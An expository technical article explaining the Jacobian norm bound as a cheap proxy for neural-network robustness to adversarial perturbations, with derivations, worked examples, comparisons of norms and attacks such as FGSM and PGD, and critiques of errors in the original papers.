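# Jacobian norm bounds as a cheap measure of neural network robustness

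## Adversarial perturbations, Jacobians and norms

The Jacobian norm bound estimates how far a neural network's outputs can move when its input changes slightly. Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020) gave it that name in *DSRNA*, while looking for image classifiers that resist deliberate tampering. It needs only the network's derivatives, so it takes less computation than the usual ways of judging robustness, which are attacking the network repeatedly or proving that no attack can succeed. A network whose outputs change slowly with its input should be hard to disrupt with a small change, though whether this holds against real attacks is an empirical question.

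An image classifier is a function that takes in D numbers and returns K numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so D is 3,072 and K is 10. The K outputs f_1(x), ..., f_K(x) are the logits, raw scores that can take any value, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It preserves their order, so the predicted label stays the same.

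An adversarial perturbation is a small vector δ, with the same dimension as the input x, that changes the network's label when added to x. If x is an image, x + δ usually looks the same to a person. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifier labels 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0% under attacks that change pixel values by at most about 3% of their range.

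### Norms and budgets

The size of a perturbation is usually measured by a p-norm, which is calculated by raising the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adding up the results and taking the p-th root. For the vector (3, −4, 0), the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values, 3 + 4 + 0 = 7, and the 2-norm is the ordinary length, √(9 + 16) = 5. As p grows, the entry with the largest absolute value dominates the sum, and in the limit the infinity-norm is that absolute value, here 4.

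The budget ε is the largest norm that δ may have. Researchers often write it as a fraction of 255 because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. An infinity-norm budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker independently move each colour value up or down by as much as eight of the original steps. The attacker also clips the result to keep every value in the permitted range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

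A perturbation budget must be stated with its norm, because the same perturbation has different sizes in different norms. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an infinity-norm of 0.031, a 2-norm of about 1.74 and a 1-norm of about 96. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) therefore uses a separate scale of budgets for each of two norms, and its "medium" attack has a budget of 8/255 in the infinity-norm and 0.5 in the 2-norm.

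No norm matches human vision very well. Hardly anyone would notice if a photograph were shifted one pixel to the left, yet the two images can be far apart in every norm. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes the norm ball (all inputs within ε of x) as a threat model that is valuable because it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible, but not as a complete theory of what looks similar.

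### The Jacobian and the loss gradient

The Jacobian J(x) is the K-by-D matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the inputs. The entry in row k and column j is the rate at which logit k changes as input j changes, with the other inputs fixed. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, J has 30,720 entries per image. Row k, written J_k, is the gradient of logit k. J would be the same at every x if the classifier were linear, but real networks are nonlinear, so J differs from one image to the next.

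Much of the literature works with the loss gradient instead. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are given the correct label. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, a vector of length D.

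By the chain rule, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, where the weight on row k is the derivative of the loss with respect to logit k. With cross-entropy, that weight is the predicted probability of class k, minus 1 if k is the correct class.

A tiny loss gradient can mean that the network is flat around a point x or merely that it is confident there, and one needs the Jacobian to tell which. Suppose a network has two inputs and two classes, and the rows of its Jacobian at x are (2, −1) and (0, 3). Class 1 is correct and gets a probability of 0.9. The loss gradient weights the rows by −0.1 and 0.1, which gives −0.1 · (2, −1) + 0.1 · (0, 3) = (−0.2, 0.4). Now add a constant to the first logit, large enough to raise the probability of class 1 to 0.999. The Jacobian does not change, since a constant has no derivative, but the loss gradient falls a hundredfold to (−0.002,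 0.004). The network does become harder to fool, but not a hundred times harder, because the gap between its two logits only roughly trebles, from 2.2 to 6.9.

### Five standard attacks

Most attacks use the loss gradient, because it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), introduced the simplest, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. The attacker computes the loss gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes a single step:

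x_adv = x + ε · sign(loss gradient at x)

Goodfellow and colleagues changed every colour value in an image by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction raised the loss. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects of thousands of them add up. In one test, a maxout network (an early deep design) misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They derived the method from the hypothesis that neural networks are too close to linear to resist such changes. The Jacobian norm bound relies on the same hypothesis, since a Jacobian describes a network exactly only where the network is linear.

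Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, usually starting from a random point inside the norm ball. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point and projects the perturbation back onto the ball whenever it exceeds the budget, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes. APGD is an adaptive version that shortens its steps based on the search's progress, so the attacker doesn't have to tune the step size by hand.

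Square is a random search that uses no gradients. The attacker tries random changes within the budget and keeps those that narrow the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit. This makes Square useful against networks whose gradients are misleading and networks whose internals the attacker cannot inspect.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, usually called C&W, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than the most damaging perturbation within a fixed budget. It has versions for the 2-norm, the infinity-norm and the "0-norm" (the number of entries changed). Hosseini and colleagues rate it as particularly effective in the 2-norm.

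Two figures summarise the effect of such an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the network misclassify. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 540 of those 900, robust accuracy is 36% and the attack success rate is 60%. Both figures depend on the attack and its budget, so they are nearly useless when quoted without them.

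Definitions also vary a little between papers. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) uses "adversarial vulnerability", the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the predicted label. This includes changes from one wrong class to another, which don't reduce accuracy, so adversarial vulnerability can exceed the network's drop in accuracy.

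### Attack, certificate and proxy

A successful attack proves that a network is not robust at that input, since anyone can check the perturbation, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that works. Robust accuracy would ideally be the share of inputs for which no harmful perturbation exists in the norm ball, but nobody can exhaustively search a ball in 3,072 dimensions. Experimenters therefore measure only an upper bound on the true value, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, and a better attack may lower it.

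Tests against weak attacks have greatly overestimated robustness. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one, reportedly cut attack success to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack later succeeded against it 100% of the time. Researchers have responded by combining attacks. AutoAttack, which the public leaderboard RobustBench uses, consists of two forms of APGD, Square and FAB, according to *NERO-Net* (2026), and an input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. This is a much stricter test than FGSM alone, but it cannot rule out that another attack would succeed.

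Measuring robustness with attacks also takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked all 6,466 distinct designs in a catalogue of small networks, each trained on three image datasets, for a total of 19,398 networks. They ran FGSM at eleven budgets, and they ran PGD with 40 steps, APGD with 100 and Square with up to 5,000 at seven budgets each. If each step counts as one pass through the network, that is as many as 36,000 passes per image, compared with one for measuring ordinary accuracy. Square accounts for nearly all of these passes, but even 40 steps of PGD at a single budget is a lot of computation when comparing thousands of networks.

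Unlike an attack, a certificate gives a radius around x within which provably no perturbation changes the label. Computing the largest such radius exactly is infeasible for networks of practical size, so verifiers compute a smaller one that can be proved. One technique bounds each layer of the network between two linear functions and composes those bounds from input to output. A network may therefore be robust well beyond the radius that anyone can certify for it. Computing certified radii also takes time. Hosseini and colleagues first built a robustness score from them, but turned to the Jacobian because differentiating the certified score took too long once they had many possible architectures to search.

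The Jacobian norm is a proxy for robustness. It does not produce an adversarial example or prove anything about a particular input, but it requires little computation. This matters most when robustness has to be judged repeatedly, at every training step or for every candidate in a large search. For this purpose, the norm has to rank networks roughly as real attacks would and fall as robustness rises, but its value does not have to be accurate.

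### From double backpropagation to the Jacobian norm bound

Penalising a network's sensitivity to its input is an older idea than adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted to improve accuracy on characters not seen in training. They reasoned that small changes in the input should not change the output much, so they added the squared norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input to the training objective, a method they named double backpropagation. This term depends on the Jacobian, but it penalises one weighted combination of the Jacobian's rows rather than every row.

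At the end of the 1990s, Flake and Pearlmutter's *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* introduced J-prop, an algorithm that includes double backpropagation as a special case. J-prop computes exactly how certain functions of the Jacobian respond to changes in the network's weights, using a fixed multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary training gradient. The aim was still to improve generalisation, along with other uses such as teaching a network a function's known slopes. In 2011 Rifai and colleagues used a similar penalty to train autoencoders, networks that learn compact descriptions of their inputs.

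Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace how the old penalty came to be used against adversarial examples. In 2015 Lyu and colleagues discussed the link between penalising gradients and training on adversarial images, but did not compare the two experimentally. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a related penalty in 2017 from formal guarantees of robustness. In 2018 Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed double backpropagation itself as a defence, without connecting it to FGSM. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made that connection by showing that, for small budgets, training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images amounts to penalising a norm of the loss gradient.

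Also in 2019, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida returned to using the full Jacobian instead of the loss gradient. They penalised its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and used random projections to estimate it with little computation.

Hosseini and colleagues used the Jacobian to choose a network's design, whereas the work above concerned how to train a network of a given design. They worked on neural architecture search, in which a program rather than a person decides which operations a network contains and how they connect, and they wanted a robustness score that the program could improve by following gradients. Their Jacobian norm bound multiplies the budget by the average norm of the Jacobian's rows, with a minus sign in front so that a higher score means a more robust network. (They swap the usual letters, writing ε for the perturbation and δ for the budget.)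 More recently, *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) tests a penalty on another norm of the Jacobian against the older penalties.

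## How the Jacobian norm bound is derived

Hosseini and colleagues start from the average distance that a network's output moves when its input is perturbed. This cannot be computed directly because it averages over every allowed perturbation, so they replace it with a quantity that depends only on the Jacobian at the unperturbed inputs. The derivation uses two approximations and one inequality.

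### From output change to row norms

For a network with K logits, the starting quantity is

A = E_x E_δ [ (1/K) Σ_k |f_k(x + δ) − f_k(x)| ]

For one input and one perturbation, we take the absolute change in each of the K logits and average the changes. We then average the result over perturbations whose p-norm is at most ε (E_δ) and over inputs (E_x).

Hosseini and colleagues use S = −A, but mistakenly write that a smaller S means a more robust network. A smaller A, and therefore a larger S, means a more robust network. For example, a network with A = 0.2 and S = −0.2 is more robust than one with A = 0.5 and S = −0.5. The 2021 conference version repeats the error, but the search is unaffected because it maximises S. That version also credits the starting quantity to Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida's *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019).

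The first step is a first-order Taylor expansion:

f_k(x + δ) − f_k(x) ≈ J_k(x)·δ

The dot means that we multiply matching entries and add up the products. The exact change is an integral of the gradient along the straight line from x to x + δ. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) gives this integral for a loss function. The Taylor expansion uses the gradient at x for the whole line, so the true change may be larger or smaller than J_k·δ. This step is therefore an approximation and not a bound.

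The approximation is exact for a network built from ReLU units as long as the perturbation doesn't switch any unit on or off, as Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. ReLU units, which many networks use, pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. While the same units stay active, the whole network is therefore a fixed linear map plus a constant. Once x + δ crosses into a region with a different pattern of active units, the slopes change and the approximation is no longer exact.

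The second step is Hölder's inequality, with 1/p + 1/q = 1:

|J_k·δ| ≤ ‖J_k‖_q · ‖δ‖_p ≤ ‖J_k‖_q · ε

For an infinity-norm budget, q is 1. No entry of δ exceeds ε in size, so input j contributes at most |J_kj|·ε, and adding these contributions gives ε times the 1-norm of the row. For a 2-norm budget, q is 2, and the inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. Unlike the Taylor step, this inequality can only err by overestimating. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) shows from the definition of the dual norm that some perturbation within the budget reaches the limit for a single row, so the inequality cannot be improved in that case.

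The rest is averaging. The inequality holds for every output, so it holds for the average over the K outputs. It also holds for every permitted δ, and δ no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the average over perturbations simply drops out. That leaves the average over inputs. Nobody has the full distribution of possible images, so Hosseini and colleagues take the mean over N of them, which is the second approximation:

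A ≲ (ε/N) Σ_i (1/K) Σ_k ‖J_k(x_i)‖_q

This is the Jacobian norm bound. Restoring the minus sign gives an approximate lower bound on S, and maximising it means making the rows of the Jacobian small. The mean over N images can be above or below the true average, but the error shrinks as N grows.

The bound does not certify robustness, because the Taylor step is approximate. For example, the network f(x) = max(0, x − 0.05) has zero derivative at x = 0, so the bound there is zero for every perturbation budget, yet a perturbation of 0.1 raises the output to 0.05. Even if the Taylor step were exact, the bound would apply to the average movement of the outputs over many images, so it would not guarantee the label of any one image.

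Hosseini and colleagues call the expression an "approximated lower bound", but elsewhere they write that their methods are "guaranteed to obtain robust architectures" because they maximise robustness metrics directly. The derivation does not support that guarantee for the Jacobian metric. Their Jacobian-based networks were slightly less robust than the ones they found with certified bounds, and they suspect the Taylor approximation is the reason.

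### A worked example

Suppose a linear network has four inputs and two outputs, and its Jacobian at x has the rows J_1 = (3, −4, 0, 0) and J_2 = (1, 1, 1, 1). Because the network is linear, the Taylor step adds no error. The budget is ε = 0.1 in the infinity-norm, so the dual norm is the 1-norm, which is 7 for the first row and 4 for the second. The bound is therefore 0.1 × (7 + 4)/2 = 0.55.

No attacker can reach 0.55, because no single change to the inputs moves both outputs by their maximum. To move the first output by its maximum of 0.7, an attacker must raise input 1 and lower input 2, or the reverse. To move the second output by its maximum of 0.4, the attacker must shift all four inputs in the same direction. The table lists the possible choices of sign when every input moves by the full 0.1. Flipping all four signs reverses both changes without altering their size, so eight rows cover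 all sixteen cases.

| Signs of δ | Size of change in f_1 | Size of change in f_2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| + − + + | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| + − − − | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| + − + − | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| + − − + | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| + + + + | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| + + + − | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| + + − + | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| + + − − | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The worst single perturbation moves the outputs by 0.45 on average. Moving some inputs by less than 0.1 can't increase this average, because the average change is a convex function of δ and so has its maximum at a corner of the permitted box. Choosing each input's sign by a coin toss gives an expected change of 0.275, which is the mean of the last column and half the bound.

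### Expected change and worst-case change

For a linear network, or to first order for any other, the three numbers always come in the same order:

E_δ [mean_k |J_k·δ|] ≤ max_δ mean_k |J_k·δ| ≤ mean_k max_δ |J_k·δ| = ε · mean_k ‖J_k‖_q

In the example, the inequality becomes 0.275 ≤ 0.45 ≤ 0.55. Hosseini and colleagues define the leftmost expression, an expected change over perturbations, and bound it by the rightmost, a worst case.

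They never specify the distribution of the perturbations, and the expected change depends heavily on it. In the example, random signs give 0.275. Perturbations drawn uniformly from the whole box, with most entries smaller than 0.1, give about 0.165. A distribution that always picks the best attack gives 0.45. The bound is 0.55 for every distribution, since Hölder's inequality holds for each δ separately.

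With real images, the gap between random and worst-case perturbations is far wider. Suppose all 3,072 entries in one row of a CIFAR-10 network's Jacobian have the same size a. The worst perturbation changes the corresponding logit by 3,072·a·ε. If the perturbation's signs are random, most contributions cancel and the expected change is about 44·a·ε, roughly a seventieth as much. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues regard this as what distinguishes adversarial noise from random noise. The dual norm appears only because the attacker chooses each entry of δ to suit the matching entry of the gradient, so the effects add up.

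The bound is better suited to judging robustness to attack than the expected change from which it is derived, because attackers don't choose perturbations at random, and a network can be very stable under random noise but still easy to fool. However, the bound is a poor estimate of the expected change.

A measure of expected change would use a different norm. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, wanted an average-case measure, because they were studying why some networks perform better than others on ordinary unseen images. They considered small Gaussian noise that is independent across inputs, with mean zero and variance σ², and derived

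E ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_2² ≈ σ² · ‖J‖_F²

where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm. (Their f is the vector of probabilities after the softmax, but the algebra is the same for logits.) The formula needs only independence, zero mean and equal variance, so it also covers the random signs in the table. The variance is 0.01 and the squared entries of the Jacobian add up to 29, which gives 0.29. The table agrees, with a mean squared change of 0.25 in the first output and 0.04 in the second.

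*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the strength of an attack by its worst case, the maximum squared change in the output over all permitted perturbations. The paper studies spiking networks, whose units communicate by discrete pulses. Its bound also includes a second-order term and has the form (ε·‖J‖ + ε²·c/2)², where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector and c measures the network's curvature.

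The remaining gap, between 0.45 and 0.55, exists because the bound allows a different perturbation for each output, while a real attacker must use the same one for all outputs. The tight value for a single perturbation comes from an operator norm, the largest output norm that a matrix can produce from an input of norm 1. Roth and colleagues use operator norms to describe how far one perturbation can move all the logits together. In the example, with inputs measured in the infinity-norm and outputs in the 1-norm, the operator norm is 9, which gives 0.1 × 9/2 = 0.45. The Jacobian norm bound instead uses 11, the sum of the absolute values of all the matrix entries, which gives 0.55.

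The operator norm is more precise but harder to compute. Roth and colleagues compute it by repeatedly passing a vector forwards and backwards through the Jacobian, and they prove that, under certain conditions, training against PGD attacks is equivalent to penalising such a norm. The Jacobian norm bound can be calculated directly from the Jacobian's entries. For 2-norm budgets, it is at most √K times the effect of the worst single perturbation, or about 3.2 times for ten classes.

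### The Frobenius norm is a different quantity

Hosseini and colleagues incorrectly state that for attacks in the 2-norm, the sum of the rows' norms, Σ_k ‖J_k‖_2, is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared row norms. In the example, the rows have norms 5 and 2, so their sum is 7, but the Frobenius norm is √(25 + 4) ≈ 5.39.

The correct relation is

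‖J‖_F ≤ Σ_k ‖J_k‖_2 ≤ √K · ‖J‖_F

The bound follows from two facts that *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses in its proofs. First, the Frobenius norm is the 2-norm of the list of row lengths, and the sum of the row lengths is the 1-norm of the same list. Second, the 1-norm of K numbers is at least their 2-norm and at most √K times their 2-norm. The sum equals the Frobenius norm only if at most one row is nonzero, and it reaches √K times the Frobenius norm when all K rows are equally long.

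Mistakenly putting the Frobenius norm into the formula can give a value too small to be an upper bound. With a 2-norm budget of 0.1, the correct bound in the example is 0.1 × 7/2 = 0.35. Using 5.39 instead of 7 gives 0.269. Yet a perturbation within the budget, in the direction of J_1 − J_2 = (2, −5, −1, −1), moves the two outputs by 0.278 on average, which exceeds 0.269 even though the network is linear.

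This result does not depend on the numbers in the example. The largest total movement of the outputs under a 2-norm budget is ε times the length of the longest vector formed by adding or subtracting the rows. If the signs are random, the mean squared length of the resulting vector is ‖J‖_F², so at least one choice of signs gives a length of ‖J‖_F or more. Hence ε·‖J‖_F/K never exceeds the first-order worst case, and the mistaken substitution turns an upper bound into a lower one. Dividing by √K instead of K gives a valid but slightly looser upper bound (0.381 in the example).

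Two networks can rank differently depending on whether they are compared by the sum of row lengths or by the Frobenius norm. A second network whose rows have lengths 6 and 0 has a sum of 6, compared with 7 for the network in the example, so it looks more robust. But it looks less robust by the Frobenius norm, which is 6 for the second network and 5.39 for the first. With ten classes, the sum of row lengths can be anywhere between 1 and about 3.2 times the Frobenius norm, depending on how evenly the sensitivity is spread over the logits.

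Researchers have often used the Frobenius norm in place of the derived bound. For their computations, Hosseini and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues' random-projection method, which estimates the squared Frobenius norm but not the length of each row. Jung and colleagues follow them and use the Frobenius norm to rank their catalogue of networks. (Their printed formula omits the square on the entries, which would give √11 ≈ 3.32 in the example. This is probably a misprint, since the method they use estimates the proper norm.) Evidence about the Frobenius norm is therefore only indirect evidence about the bound that Hosseini and colleagues derived.

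The Frobenius norm does bound the length of the whole output change. To first order, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_2 is at most ‖J‖_F · ‖δ‖_2. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses this inequality for language models, where the input is the model's internal state and the outputs are the probabilities of possible next words. For the example network and a 2-norm budget of 0.1, the bound is 0.539, and the largest possible length of the output change is about 0.500.

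For infinity-norm attacks, Hosseini and colleagues call the sum of row norms the "l_1 norm" of the Jacobian. This is correct if the term means the sum of the absolute values of all the entries, which is 11 in the example. Many textbooks use the same term for the largest column sum, which is 5.

### Bounding the loss with one gradient

The same two steps work for the training loss in place of the logits. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expand the loss to first order and find that the largest increase under a budget of ε is

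max_δ |L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≈ ε · ‖loss gradient‖_q

The loss gradient is a single vector, so the attacker only has to match δ to it, with no other rows that require different signs. This gives an equality where the Jacobian version has an inequality. The only approximation is the Taylor step.

Suppose class 1 is the correct class in the example and the network gives it a probability of 0.9. With cross-entropy, the weights on the two rows are −0.1 and 0.1, so the loss gradient is (−0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1). Its 1-norm is 0.9, so the predicted worst increase in the loss is 0.09. FGSM reaches this predicted increase with δ = (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which is one of the perturbations that gave 0.45 with its signs flipped.

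The actual increase in the loss is larger, about 0.136. The logits in this example are exactly linear in the input, but cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the first-order estimate is always too low for a linear network. The Jacobian norm bound avoids this error because it bounds the change in the logits rather than the loss. The loss version is therefore more precise in the Hölder step but less precise in the Taylor step, and it also shrinks whenever the network is confident.

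*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) connects the two versions. Cross-entropy gives each row of the Jacobian a weight of at most 1 in absolute value. For an infinity-norm budget of ε, the first-order increase in the loss is therefore at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the Jacobian, which is K times the Jacobian norm bound at that input. This means a network with small rows cannot have a large loss gradient. The limit can be loose: in the example, it is 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, while the actual increase is 0.136.

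For 2-norm attacks, Wu and Li replace the sum of absolute values with the squared Frobenius norm and get a bound of ε/2 + (ε/2)·C²·‖J‖_F², where the constant C is at most √2 for cross-entropy. They call the resulting training objectives an "approximate upper bound" on the loss under attack. They multiply the Jacobian term by an adjustable factor because the bounds may be too strict to train with. If that factor is small enough, the objective is no longer an upper bound, even to first order.

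## Why the dual norm appears, and what it says about input size

The Jacobian norm bound uses the q-norm of each row because it equals the largest first-order change in the corresponding output that a perturbation of unit p-norm can cause.

### The worst perturbation for each norm

For any norm on perturbations, the dual norm of a vector g is

‖g‖_* = max { g·δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }

The largest first-order change under a budget of ε is therefore ε·‖g‖_*. For a p-norm budget, the dual norm ‖·‖_* is the q-norm from Hölder's inequality, as Zhao proves. The perturbation that reaches this maximum differs greatly between norms.

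An infinity-norm budget limits each input separately. The attacker pushes every input to its limit, up where its entry in the gradient g is positive and down where it is negative, so δ = ε·sign(g). If g is the loss gradient, this is FGSM. The resulting change is ε times the 1-norm of g.

A 2-norm budget limits the length of δ. A vector of fixed length has the largest dot product with g when it points in the same direction as g, so δ = ε·g/‖g‖_2. Each input therefore changes in proportion to its gradient entry.

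A 1-norm constraint limits the attacker's total change across all inputs to ε. To first order, changing input i by one unit changes the output by |g_i|, so the attacker does best by putting the whole change into the input with the largest |g_i|. The output then changes by ε‖g‖_∞, where the infinity-norm ‖g‖_∞ is that largest |g_i|.

The table applies all three budgets to the row (3, −4, 0, 0) from the earlier example, with ε = 0.1.

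| Norm of the budget | A worst δ | Change in the output | Dual norm of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinity-norm | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) | 0.7 | 7 (1-norm) |
| 2-norm | (0.06, −0.08, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 5 (2-norm) |
| 1-norm | (0, −0.1, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 4 (infinity-norm) |

The infinity-norm attack does the most damage here only because the same ε allows a larger set of perturbations under that norm. Every perturbation with a 1-norm of at most 0.1 also has a 2-norm of at most 0.1, and every perturbation with a 2-norm of at most 0.1 also has an infinity-norm of at most 0.1.

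### When the measure and the attack use different norms

Measuring gradients in the wrong norm can rank networks incorrectly by robustness. Suppose one network has the gradient (5, 0, 0, 0) and another has (2, 2, 2, 2). Their 2-norms are 5 and 4, so the second is more robust against a 2-norm attack. Their 1-norms are 5 and 8, so the second is less robust against an infinity-norm attack. With 3,072 inputs, the 1-norm can be anywhere from 1 to 55 times the 2-norm, so two networks with equal 2-norms could in principle differ 55-fold in their first-order response to a sign attack.

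An attack's apparent strength also depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation, because an attack designed for one norm doesn't make full use of the perturbation allowed under another. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran several attacks on the same ten networks. The two attacks designed for the infinity-norm appeared the most effective when perturbations were capped in that norm, but the 2-norm attacks appeared more effective when the cap was in the 2-norm. These included DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the label changes.

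The mismatch matters little when comparing ordinary image classifiers with the same input size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and found that the average 1-norm and average 2-norm of the loss gradient were almost exactly proportional, with the same slope for every training method, so either norm ranks the networks in the same order. They explain this by assuming that the gradient's entries behave like uncorrelated random numbers with mean zero and equal variance. For a long vector of that kind, the 1-norm is close to a constant times √D times the 2-norm. If the entries are Gaussian, the constant is about 0.8, which makes the ratio of the norms about 44 for CIFAR-10. The slope changed with image size, but not simply in proportion to √D, so the explanation is incomplete.

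The proportionality depends on sensitivity being spread over the inputs in roughly the same way in every network. Attacks that change only a few inputs show how it can fail when the spread differs.

### Sparse attacks

Sparse attacks limit how many inputs the attacker may change. This count, called the "0-norm", is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count the same. It also has no useful dual, because if the attacker may change even one input by any amount, g·δ has no maximum unless g is zero.

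Capping the size of each change as well limits how much the output can change to first order. If the attacker may change k inputs by at most ε each, the largest first-order change in one output is ε times the sum of the k largest absolute entries of the gradient g. That sum is the infinity-norm of g when k = 1 and the 1-norm when k = D. For k in between, it depends on how the gradient's magnitude is distributed across the inputs as well as on the total.

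*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with neural operators, networks that map functions to functions and serve as fast substitutes for physics simulations. The paper's four networks predicted pressure and flow in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs: the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and 100 values of heat flux along the wall. All four had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on clean data. The attacker changed a few inputs within physical limits and succeeded if the prediction error exceeded 30%.

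They measured sensitivity by the columns of the Jacobian instead of its rows. Column i contains the response of all 15,908 outputs to input i, and its 2-norm s_i measures that input's overall influence. To describe how widely influence is spread, they define an effective dimension:

d_eff = (Σ_i s_i)² / Σ_i s_i²

The effective dimension equals 1 if a single input has all the influence and 102 if all inputs have the same influence. For a single gradient, it is the squared ratio of the 1-norm to the 2-norm, so the proportionality in the CIFAR-10 networks means that those networks have nearly the same effective dimension.

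| Network | Mean column norm | d_eff | Success, 1 input changed | Success, 3 inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 0.0008 | 4.35 | 17.1% | 94.5% |
| POD-DeepONet | 0.0003 | 1.02 | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| NOMAD | 0.0022 | 31.32 | 8.6% | 22.6% |
| MIMONet | 0.0023 | 31.93 | 9.4% | 13.1% |

S-DeepONet has much lower total sensitivity than NOMAD and MIMONet, whose mean column norms are almost three times as large, but changing three inputs was enough to break it in 94.5% of cases. Its sensitivity is concentrated in four or five inputs, so a sparse attack can exploit most of it. The attack searched without using gradients, but for S-DeepONet the inputs it chose matched the Jacobian's column norms with a correlation of 0.99. The individual column norms therefore showed which inputs were vulnerable, and averaging them removed that information.

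Concentration alone doesn't predict attack success either. POD-DeepONet is the most concentrated of the four models, yet three-input attacks succeeded against it far less often than against S-DeepONet. Roy and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on both concentration and magnitude. They attribute POD-DeepONet's relative resistance to its small mean column norm and to an output stage that can combine only 32 fixed patterns.

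However, the small mean is partly an effect of the concentration. The 100 heat-flux inputs have practically no influence in POD-DeepONet, so they pull the average down however strong the other inputs are. The largest column norm is more informative, and a rough lower bound for it is the total divided by d_eff. This is about 0.030 for POD-DeepONet, 0.019 for S-DeepONet and 0.007 for the other two. The networks rank in the same order by the success of attacks that change one input. Changing a second and third input helps the attacker a lot against S-DeepONet but hardly at all against POD-DeepONet. A Jacobian norm should match the perturbations the attacker can make. This follows from the algebra as well as from these results, which cover only four networks on one engineering problem.

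### Adversarial noise and random noise

In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the worst perturbation moved a logit about 70 times as far as one with random signs. This ratio grows in proportion to √D, where D is the number of inputs.

If every entry of a gradient has size 1/√D, its 2-norm is 1 for any D. The sign attack then moves the output by √D·ε, which is about 55ε for D = 3,072, while a perturbation of the same size with random signs moves it by only about 0.8ε on average.

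| Pixels per side | D | Sign attack | Random signs, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 55ε | 0.8ε |
| 64 | 12,288 | 111ε | 0.8ε |
| 128 | 49,152 | 222ε | 0.8ε |
| 256 | 196,608 | 443ε | 0.8ε |

Trying many random perturbations doesn't help much. At D = 3,072, the chance that random signs have even a tenth of the sign attack's effect is about one in 30 million. The gap also appears outside the infinity-norm. A perturbation with the same Euclidean length as the sign attack but a random direction also moves the output by about 0.8ε on average.

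The same contrast appears in actual attacks on the neural operators, even with only 102 inputs. Random changes to three inputs of S-DeepONet succeeded 1.0% of the time, while the search succeeded 94.5% of the time within the same limits.

But an attacker doesn't need to find one exact direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on, for 50 directions. The distance to the decision boundary, where the label changes, grew slowly from one direction to the next. Random mixtures of these directions usually reached the boundary at similar distances. The measurements cover only mixtures that stayed within the valid pixel range, which could be as few as 40% of them for the conventionally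 trained network.

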